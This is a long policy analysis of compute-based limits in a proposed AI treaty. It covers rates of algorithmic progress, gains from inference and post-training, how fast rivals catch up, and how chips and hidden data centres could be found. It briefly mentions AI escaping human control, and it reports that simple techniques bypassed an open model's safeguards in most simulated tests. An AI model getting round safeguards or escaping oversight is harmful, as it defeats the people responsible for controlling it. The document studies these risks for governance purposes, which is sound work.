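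This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. It also assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, the first author, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that correcting this assumption might lower the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine.

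A simpler approach is to choose a capability level and record the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Scher (2025) did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* for models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty, fitted a line at each level to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. The median estimate was a factor of 16 per year, while an average weighted toward the levels with better data gave a factor of 57.

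The results at single capability levels ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000. Grok 3 was the first recorded model at the level with the highest figure, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Training methods don't improve that much in a week, so the drop reflects a difference between two companies that had been working in parallel. When a reader objected that wasteful models like Grok 3 were driving the results, Scher removed the two most suspect ones and still got 16 and 44. A comparison of two models from the same company also shows fast progress. In about seven and a half months, the Chinese company Alibaba went from Qwen2.5-72B to a smaller, more capable Qwen3 model trained with a tenth of the compute, equivalent to about 40 times a year.

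Some of this apparent progress is not a real saving. Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which doesn't appear in the training total, and newer developers have had more opportunity to tune their models to the benchmarks. The main estimates are:

| Source | Period and stage | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training | About 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Recent models, mostly pre-training | About 6 times with its main method, 10 with a direct comparison |
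| Scher | 2023–2025, some post-training gains included | 16 to 60 times measured, 20 as an overall judgement (80% interval 2 to 200) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Early 2026, all training | About 10 times as a best guess (80% interval 2 to 50) |

In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) reports that central estimates in the literature range from 3 to 60 times a year. The full uncertainty is wider, because this range covers only central estimates.

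Scher's figures describe *catch-up*, meaning how fast others can reproduce a capability that somebody already has. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs. If a treaty stopped everyone from building a dangerous model, followers would have no such model to learn from, and the lower estimates would be more relevant. If the international body built one, and outsiders had access to it or stole it, the higher estimates would apply.

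### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without improvements from the past decade, and measured how much more compute the models without them needed to reach the same loss.

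The improvements tested in small models reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 altogether. Adding other studies' estimates for further improvements brought the total to less than a factor of 100. Ho and colleagues had calculated a gain of about 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023, so most of the progress seemed to be unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of it by varying the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. At a loss that small models could easily reach, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. When they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical size of a notable training run in 2023, the gains were:

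352 (transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of weights and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The first two factors grow with scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress might have amounted to only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

This is encouraging for supporters of compute limits. If methods help mostly in large training runs, a developer below the limit gains less from them, and researchers who can't do such runs may not discover the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

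The result for 2023 calls for caution because it depends on a very long extrapolation from experiments that used no more than about 10^18 FLOP. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Anson Ho observes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Proposed limits are also high compared with the 2023 scale that Gundlach and colleagues used. Even 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times that scale, so a developer under that limit could still use every gain they identified. A limit would hold back only methods whose benefits appear above it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute doesn't grow much in that time, so most of the improvement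 they measure should come from changes that don't depend on larger runs.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and a treaty forbids training above 10^24. The margin is a factor of 100. If the required compute falls by the same factor every year, the time until a lawful run can produce the capability is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

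With a tenfold reduction each year, this is log(100) ÷ log(10), or 2 years. The table also shows when 16 H100s would be enough to reach the same capability. This is the largest cluster that could escape monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and by their assumptions about speed, it can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year.

| Yearly reduction | Capability falls under the 10^24 limit | A year on 16 H100s is enough |
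|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

A larger margin prolongs a compute limit's usefulness less than one might expect. If the capability needed 10^27 FLOP today, the limit would last 6.3 years at the slowest rate, 3 years at the middle rate and 1.7 years at the fastest. Making the limit ten times stricter would add the same extra time, but it would also forbid a much wider range of harmless models.

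The calculation assumes steady progress, which is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare design changes. By their estimate, the move from LSTMs to transformers eventually brought a 352-fold gain, which is more than the margin in this example. A limit could therefore look safe for years and then fail because of one discovery.

### GPT-4o and o1

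Even at a single point in time, a computing operation can add far more capability in one kind of training than in another. In 2025, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind illustrated this with two OpenAI models, o1 and the conventional chat model GPT-4o. They believe OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems at length.

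GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On hard competition maths problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The reasoning training for o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pre-training, the scores would hardly have improved.

If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as Epoch AI estimates, the total for o1 would be at most about 4.2 × 10^25. Almost any compute threshold would put the two models on the same side. But OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model, and part of the difference in capability comes from o1 thinking for longer when it answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence, because its developers tracked its performance during reinforcement learning. Its score on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the reinforcement learning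 used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

A separate limit on post-training, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, partly addresses this. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about six times the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP. But the amount of capability each operation adds keeps changing. In 2025, the compute that companies used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Any fixed conversion rate between pre-training and post-training compute would have been out of date within a year.

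### Compute that the usual rules leave out

The usual compute total covers the pre-training and post-training of the final model. The article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind lists several large uses of compute that this total leaves out.

One is *synthetic data*, which is training material written by another model. Generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. The EU's AI Act counts this compute, but the 2023 US executive order did not. Neither rule clearly covers newer practices, such as using models to grade and filter data or to build simulated environments for training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used models to build such environments for Kimi K2.

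The usual totals also leave out the compute used to develop the *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train one, and its quality largely determines what the main model learns. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward model for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Distillation has the largest effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's training, so developers can use distillation to stay under a compute limit.

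Drafters could define training more broadly, as Aguirre does, and count all of this. But the total would still weight every operation equally, and nobody knows how much each type contributes or how the types interact. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind distinguish more efficient pre-training from new kinds of training. Policymakers could keep up with the first by adjusting the threshold from time to time, but developers are doing both, so adjusting one number probably won't be enough.

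### The case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the most detailed academic case against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to miss the models that matter. Some of her evidence came from small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many weights as Falcon 180B, a model released about seven months earlier.

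Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24. The models differ less in compute than in parameter count because Meta trained Llama on much more data. Even so, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid Falcon, the weaker model, and allow Llama. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

Dean Ball, a US policy writer, objected on economic grounds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). US banking law applies stricter rules to larger banks, and this works well enough because banks want to grow. AI companies, however, already want to reduce their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less compute. Ball argued that this leaves regulators with two bad options. They can raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but then smaller developers reach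 last year's dangerous level unregulated. Or they can keep it fixed and eventually regulate much of the industry.

Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Does it matter that compute is only a rough filter?

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) replies that a threshold doesn't have to be precise if it only decides which models to test. New dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. Regulators can test those, restrict any that prove dangerous, and raise the threshold if none do. Without a threshold, they would have to test thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and this testing would burden small companies most.

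This is convincing for a reporting duty. A rising threshold also makes sense there, because regulators mainly want to notice the first model with a new dangerous ability.

A reservation has no such second stage, and the article in Transformer itself says it would be foolish to let compute alone decide whether a company may release a model. A reservation must also stop every developer after the first, including those who arrive years later with better methods and cheaper chips, so it doesn't help much that the danger first appeared in a very large model.

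This is more serious for some dangers than for others. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, when both benefit from better methods and hardware. They prove that the fixed-budget developer eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. On some measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the developer with growing spending can stay ahead indefinitely.

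Helping a novice make a known pathogen takes a roughly fixed level of capability, so models trained with little compute will probably be able to do it at some point, whatever the leading developers do. A military advantage over a rival depends more on being ahead. A compute limit should therefore stay useful for longer against a race for superiority than against the spread of a fixed skill. Superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into either category. If a system needs only a certain level of ability to escape human control, the compute needed to reach that level will also fall.

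### Lowering the limit

Ball considers raising a compute threshold or leaving it unchanged, but a treaty could also lower it as methods improve. Barnett treats these reductions as a necessary part of any regime that relies on training limits.

If compute requirements fall tenfold each year, the parties would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two to keep the same margin. The chip limit would have to fall too, because sixteen H100s could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. For that run to take two years, as a run at the original limit would have on the same chips, the parties would have to monitor any equipment faster than about a sixth of one H100, which includes some gaming graphics cards. Barnett expects compute-based control to become infeasible at around this point, when a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model. If requirements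 fall threefold each year instead, the parties would reach the same position after about four years.

Lowering a limit is also harder politically than raising one, because each cut forbids work that was lawful the year before and is justified by estimates of progress that differ by a factor of 20. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act allows changes to its threshold but gives no formula for them, and that one group of experts has recommended raising it tenfold. Raising the threshold is reasonable for a rule meant to follow the frontier, but it would be the wrong direction for a reservation. A treaty would therefore have to settle in advance who may lower the limit and on what evidence.

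### Restricting research

The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, more efficient, or easier to train across scattered chips. Barnett thinks some such restriction is probably necessary if governments want to hold back AI for more than a few months.

By the formula for the life of a limit, a hundredfold margin lasts ten years only if required compute falls by a factor of no more than about 1.6 a year, and twenty years only if the factor is no more than about 1.26. Even the lowest central estimate in Barnett's range is a factor of 3 a year, so a ban would have to prevent most of the current progress.

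A ban might come close to this at first. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, and a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. The compute limit would also help if Gundlach and colleagues are right that researchers need large runs to recognise the best methods.

The ban would also have to cover much more than algorithms. Anson Ho suggests that most recent progress may have come from better data, which companies buy from specialised suppliers for billions of dollars a year. A ban that ignored data would miss a large source of progress. But writing exam questions for a model or filtering web pages for quality doesn't look like dangerous research, and companies do the same work for narrow, harmless products, so banning it would restrict a lot of ordinary software development.

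Checking that rival states obey such a ban is harder than counting their chips, because researchers can move to uncooperative countries and governments may refuse to open classified programmes. Restrictions on human researchers would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research suggests that this may happen before any treaty is in place.

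A reporting duty can work without research restrictions, because lawmakers lose some information when a threshold becomes outdated but can correct it later. For a reservation, the restrictions largely determine how long the limit lasts. The hundredfold margin in the example lasts between one and four years without them, which might still be enough time to negotiate something better. Adding the restrictions would mean reserving certain kinds of knowledge as well as large training runs, and the treaty would lose much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

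## When do a training run's capabilities appear?

Even if research on better methods stopped, some of a training run's capabilities would appear only after the run ended, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model for as long as they use it. The developer has to assemble chips and a building months before the run ends. This timing matters for a reservation because other countries can stop a violation only after the first sign of it and before anyone uses what it produces.

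### From chips to copies

| Stage | Duration | Evidence under an input line | Evidence under a capability line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Depends on supply | Orders and deliveries | None |
| Building the data centre | 4 to 12 months for the fastest large sites | Construction, power supply, number of chips | None |
| Pre-training | Weeks to about 9 months | Chips in use, FLOP so far | Scores of unfinished models |
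| Post-training | Weeks to months | Extra FLOP, if the rules count it | Rising scores, sometimes sharply |
| Testing | Often undisclosed | Very little | The main test results |
| Internal use | None to several months | Inference compute, which most rules ignore | Results on real work, if the company shares them |
| Release | Immediate | Nothing new | Results with other people's tools |
| Copying by others | Roughly 2 to 7 months | Rivals' training runs | Scores of rival models |

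*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest planned construction schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and that the fastest completed frontier facility took about 4 months to build.

Epoch AI finds that pre-training runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake one that started too early. It also finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and expects them to reach this limit around 2027.

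The time between pre-training and release varies more. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Companies seldom publish how much of this time goes to testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists testing periods but leaves out many models because nobody disclosed how long the outside testers had.

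Outsiders know less about internal use than about any other stage. A company can use a model in its own research months before anyone else can try it. If the feared capability is automated AI research, the danger starts then, and a test required only before release comes too late.

### How much warning does each line give?

Finke uses the four-month construction time to recommend how much notice a country should give before leaving a compute treaty. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them, so members would need time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement, as about seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study have a longer notice period.

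A country that already has a data centre gives much less warning. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s serving existing models, with the treaty's permission, and switches them to training at 40% of their top speed. The chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so the run passes 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in 29 days, but would take more than nine months to reach 10^27. Existing data centres are also growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold each year since 2024.

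Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI available. They note that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Under their draft, the warning has to come from inspectors who notice that chips have been switched from running existing AI to training new models.

A low limit also makes construction less useful as a warning of a forbidden run. A run just above 10^24 FLOP can use chips in an existing building, but a run above 10^27 FLOP needs a site so large that other countries would probably notice it long before training began.

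A capability-based criterion can't give any warning before training starts. During training, tests of checkpoints can give perhaps days or weeks of warning. Its advantage over an input-based criterion is that it can reflect changes in a model after the developer has stopped training it.

### Gains without a new large run

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many such changes and sorted them into five types:

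- tools, such as a web browser or calculator
- prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step
- *scaffolding*, which is software that organises the model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies
- choosing the best of many attempted answers
- better data for light further training

To compare them, they calculated a *compute-equivalent gain*:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model without the improvement ÷ training compute actually used

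Toolformer, for example, was a small model that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The extra training used about 0.1% of the original compute. In another case, a model made 100 attempts at each maths problem, and a second model rated them and submitted the best. This was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation.

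Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the further training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were often limited to one kind of task, whereas more pre-training tends to help with everything. The survey is now dated because developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so a new model's score already includes some of the gains. It is still unclear how much a current model can be improved after it is finished.

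### Measured gains in 2026

Inference compute alone can make a large difference to a model's capabilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of the same models with different token budgets. The main measure was the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how many hours they take a human expert. On cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14.

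This sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress at the rate AISI had estimated, with time horizons doubling every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. An inspector who tested with the smaller budget would therefore mistake a current model for one about a year old.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so the error grows over time. The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with how long the task would take a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the full attacks that matter most for a treaty. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

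More inference does not help on every task. On a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. If that is right, capabilities in cyberattack and AI research are more likely to improve after training than those in laboratory biology, where an experiment may take days to show a mistake.

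A little further training can also change a result quickly. In April 2026, no model could complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on a power plant. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the parts involving ordinary IT systems, according to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A treaty that identified models by name would have treated the two checkpoints as one model.

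Moonshot AI provides a larger example. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reports that K3.1 Pro gained 312 points over K3 on an Elo ranking of models by realistic work tasks. A lead of that size normally means winning about 86% of direct comparisons. Moonshot made this gain in about three months without starting a new model.

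Tools and scaffolding can improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute. Their effect is harder to measure separately because companies keep changing them. Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind note that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools. They also cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gets much of its ability from the software around the model.

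### When a cleared model crosses a capability line

A test result applies only to a model with the tools and budget used in the test. If either changes, a model that passed can later exceed the limit even though nobody has broken a rule. AISI suggests testing at several budgets to see whether the score is still rising. If it is, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A treaty could therefore require testers to raise the budget until the score levels off, but this may be expensive at the frontier, and it would not cover tools that nobody has invented yet.

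Davidson and colleagues recommend a *safety buffer*, which means acting at a lower level of capability than the one experts consider dangerous. This buffer might have to be large. If later improvements could be worth as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, the buffer would equal about two years of growth, since Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute grows four to five times a year. A company applying this buffer to its own policy would add safeguards early, but a reservation would close two years' worth of models to everyone outside the international body, even though most of those models might never become dangerous.

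The alternative is to repeat the tests every few months, which works as long as someone controls the model. If a model fails a later test and the company runs it on its own servers, an authority can order the company to restrict it or hand it over. The treaty would need to specify in advance what happens in that case, because the company would possess a forbidden model despite having followed every rule. If the company has already published the weights, the authority can no longer remove the danger found by the test.

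### What an input line leaves out

The largest gap in existing compute rules is their failure to cover inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but they span the full range between the US reporting threshold and the strict threshold of Scher and colleagues.

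Drafters cannot close this gap simply by adding inference to the total. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, a third of the figure for training. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so an attempt with 100 million tokens takes:

2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 10^8 ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is 0.2% of the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the lowest training limit in any proposal with numbers. Doing that much computation in five hours takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, the top speed of a single H100. Aguirre's limit on how fast a model may produce output is 100,000 times higher. His limit might restrain a superintelligent system that needed enormous computing power to run, but it would not affect a single model attacking a company network. A limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop ordinary programming work.

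Restricting memory is more promising for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, which take up 1,500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, so anyone running the whole model on AI chips would have to use a declared facility. The rule would not cover smaller models, or large ones run slowly from ordinary computer memory. In an August 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models that fit on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

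Counting chips also understates how much inference they can do. Bogaart and colleagues note that a new chip's inference performance can improve by much more than its FLOP/s. With newer chips, a country could stay within a limit set in H100-equivalents and still run far more copies of a model, or run each for longer.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They describe the move toward inference, which began with OpenAI's o1, as an early sign that AI may stop depending on large training runs. A method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to their treaty and might arrive with little warning. But their definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Research on better prompts would apparently remain legal, and research on scaffolding probably would too.

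### Models older than the treaty

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP also covers models older than the treaty. How much further training this permits depends on the size of the model:

| Original training compute | Further training allowed |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | About 3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0.1% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 0.02% |

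Most of the light training in the survey by Davidson and colleagues used less than 1% of the original training compute. The treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow the equivalent for DeepSeek-V3, but for a model the size of Grok 4 it would rule out even the 0.1% that Toolformer used. The limit should probably be proportionally stricter for larger models, since a more capable model needs less improvement to become dangerous. However, Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how the gains change as models get larger, so nobody can calculate the maximum gain in capability that the limit would allow.

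For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the limit would allow further training on about 160 billion tokens, which is plenty for teaching a model a specialised subject from documents. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because the model has to generate many attempts for each thing it learns. An inspector would need Moonshot's records to tell whether the step from K3 to K3.1 Pro would have been legal.

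The limit cannot remove what older models can already do, so its starting date matters. Scher and colleagues chose their thresholds with the models of mid-2025 in mind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost certainly well above the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because it would pass that after 1.6 trillion tokens of training, and DeepSeek had already used nearly 15 trillion for V3 in 2024. A treaty that took effect in 2025 would have prevented Kimi K3.1 Pro, but one that takes effect in 2027 would have to let people keep using it and anything else developers had published by then.

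### How soon others catch up

*Open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, show how long a new capability stays with the company that first developed it.

| Measure | Lag behind the best closed models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, Raschka | 93 days | December 2026 |
| General index, Epoch AI | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
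| Cyber, AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | July 2026 |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind at release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

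Barry's cyber figure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a gap of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on simulated networks. An open model may therefore match a closed one on individual skills before it can combine them in a long attack.

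All of these measurements start when a closed model becomes public. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A rival may therefore have had more time to catch up than measured, and a government that learns of a capability only at release learns of it after months of internal use.

The gap between countries is similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If only the leading country stopped, a rival would catch up in about that time.

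These intervals are very short for diplomacy. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to Scher and colleagues. If governments began negotiating only after a test revealed a dangerous capability, the capability would be freely available long before they finished. A capability line can work only if the treaty already exists when the first model crosses it.

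The lags also come from a world without a treaty, where followers catch up partly by doing large training runs of their own. A compute limit would forbid those runs, so an effective reservation would probably lengthen the lag for new capabilities, though not for those already in published models.

### After release

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much defenders can do with a lead of a few months. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an Anthropic analysis, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. Simple techniques got past its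 safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Soon afterwards, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes its security fixes before they reach users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built working exploits for six versions, for about $1,000 each. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and here defenders can use it to repair software and shorten the delay before users receive an update. The same few months would help much less against a new pathogen, which might require a vaccine, and not at all if the first model to reach the dangerous level escaped human control.

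A company that keeps its model's weights private can still monitor users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. An authority could still limit further training and look for large clusters that run the model, but it would have to tolerate small-scale use, including use of any new abilities that users discovered.

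## Can one state check another's compliance?

A government that gives up frontier development will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. Under an input-based criterion, most of that evidence concerns chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide its collection into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and checking what known chips are doing. Failure at any one can undermine the other two, since even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not detect an undeclared one. Under a capability-based criterion, inspectors also need access to the models, which is much harder to arrange between rivals.

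### Tracking new chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the few companies that make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips and does most of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and follow the chip through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the parties refuse transfers to anywhere else by default and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

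Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips and could send inspectors to watch. A broken chip would count as working until that body certified its destruction, so an owner could not report chips as scrap and keep using them.

Nobody runs a system like this yet. US export controls on AI chips come closest, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to verify who uses a chip after its sale or to notice when a buyer passes it on through a third country. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect tracking to work with today's industry. If it failed, the parties could halt production at a handful of plants, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Theft or diversion in transit is a bigger worry if the training limit is low, because a violator then needs fewer chips, and a hundred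 H100s fill only about 13 standard servers.

### Finding hidden chips

Tracking covers only chips made after the treaty starts, and millions already exist. Scher and colleagues would not rely on governments to hand these over voluntarily, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. If tracking works, though, the search for hidden chips mainly has to succeed once, when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards.

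Sales records and company documents account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

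An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large data centres and found buildings that house about 15% of the chips. A search that included smaller sites would find more. The ownership records are also weakest for China, where an American inspector would need them most. Epoch AI could link the 1.12 million Chinese chips to the country but not to particular companies.

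Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which depends on the size of the site:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Too much cooling for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
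| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Cooling towers stand out beside a small building. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection gets much worse for smaller sites.

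Electricity records have similar limits. A power company can see a constant 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals have steady loads too. US officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw far more than 10 megawatts. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts blends in with millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need help from the local power company, and a hostile government could refuse to allow it.

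The figure of 10,000 rests on a single open study, in which a researcher built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The study tested no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true cut-off might be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they also think a government that actively concealed a site might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

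### How much could a hidden site train?

The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty assumes that an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of its top speed, or about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. On the same assumption, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would reach the strict threshold in:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.01 × 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The table gives the times for other sites and limits:

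| Training limit | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
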